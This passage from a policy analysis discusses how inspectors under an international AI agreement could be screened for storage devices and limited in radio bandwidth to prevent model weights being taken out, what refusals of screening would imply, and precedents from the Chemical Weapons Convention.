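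Mutual screening would need an exception to these immunities in the agreement. Inspectors would go through the same scanner as the staff, at the same sensitivity, and a volunteer from each side would test it by carrying a memory card through. A host guard could run the scanner for inspectors while another inspector watches. To protect their notes, inspectors could write on paper supplied by the host and carry it in a folder that guards scan for electronics but don't read. Any device with storage would stay behind for both sides to destroy, since erasing solid-state drives is unreliable.

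The rules would also need to cover radio. Chemical inspectors are allowed to communicate with their headquarters in code on their own approved equipment, and an AI inspector with a fast connection could send data out without carrying anything. A cap of 1 kilobyte per second would let through about 300 MB in 84 hours, which is plenty for written reports but too little for a large model or even the half-gigabyte adapter described earlier.

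Inspectors would lose some dignity and a few minutes a day if they accepted the same screening as staff. But if an employee asked why a foreign official could walk around the scanner, the inspectors could answer that they go through it too.

### What a refusal would mean

Refusing screening is evidence of a violation only to the extent that guilty hosts refuse more often than innocent ones. Suppose inspectors start with a 20% suspicion that a site broke the rules. If screening is optional, perhaps 90% of guilty hosts would refuse, but so would 60% of innocent ones, for reasons of privacy or secrecy. A refusal would then raise the suspicion only to about 27%. If the agreement required screening and only 5% of innocent hosts refused, while guilty hosts refused as often as before, a refusal would raise it to about 82%. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why a right to screen that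 hosts have accepted in advance is more useful to inspectors than a request at the gate.

It also matters who refuses:

| Who refuses | A possible innocent reason | What inspectors could reasonably conclude |
|---|---|---|
| An employee | Privacy, religion or a medical condition | Very little, unless the person handled the weights and rejects every alternative |
| The company | Trade secrets or cautious lawyers | Something about the company, little about the government |
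| A court | The accuser gave too little evidence | Almost nothing about the site |
| The government | Military secrets | A good deal, if the agreement requires screening and the government offers no alternative |

A court's refusal doesn't release the state from its treaty obligations. Tanzman and colleagues note that a ratified treaty binds a state internationally even where it has no effect in domestic law. The state would still have to give inspectors another way to resolve the suspicion, such as an interview, access to the exit footage or a second scan by a guard of the same sex as the employee.

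The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves the final judgment to governments. Inspectors report the facts and how much access and cooperation they received, and the OPCW's Executive Council decides whether anyone broke the rules. The Council also considers whether the state that requested the inspection abused its right to do so, and if it did, can consider making that state pay some of the cost. If a state fails to correct a violation, the conference of all member states can suspend its rights under the treaty. The conference can also bring grave cases to the UN Security Council.

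In routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can record an "uncertainty" when poor records or a lack of access prevent them from confirming that a plant is complying. The UK government warns companies that such findings are very rare and suggest to other countries that the host state may be breaking the convention. It also tells companies to use managed access sparingly, because routine use makes inspectors suspicious.

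AI inspectors could use a similar finding for people who leave unscreened. If three of 500 employees refused screening on the first day and none had access to the weights, inspectors would need only a sentence about them in the report. If the only three people who could copy the weights refused screening and every alternative, then went home that night, inspectors should record an uncertainty and ask to interview all three the next morning.
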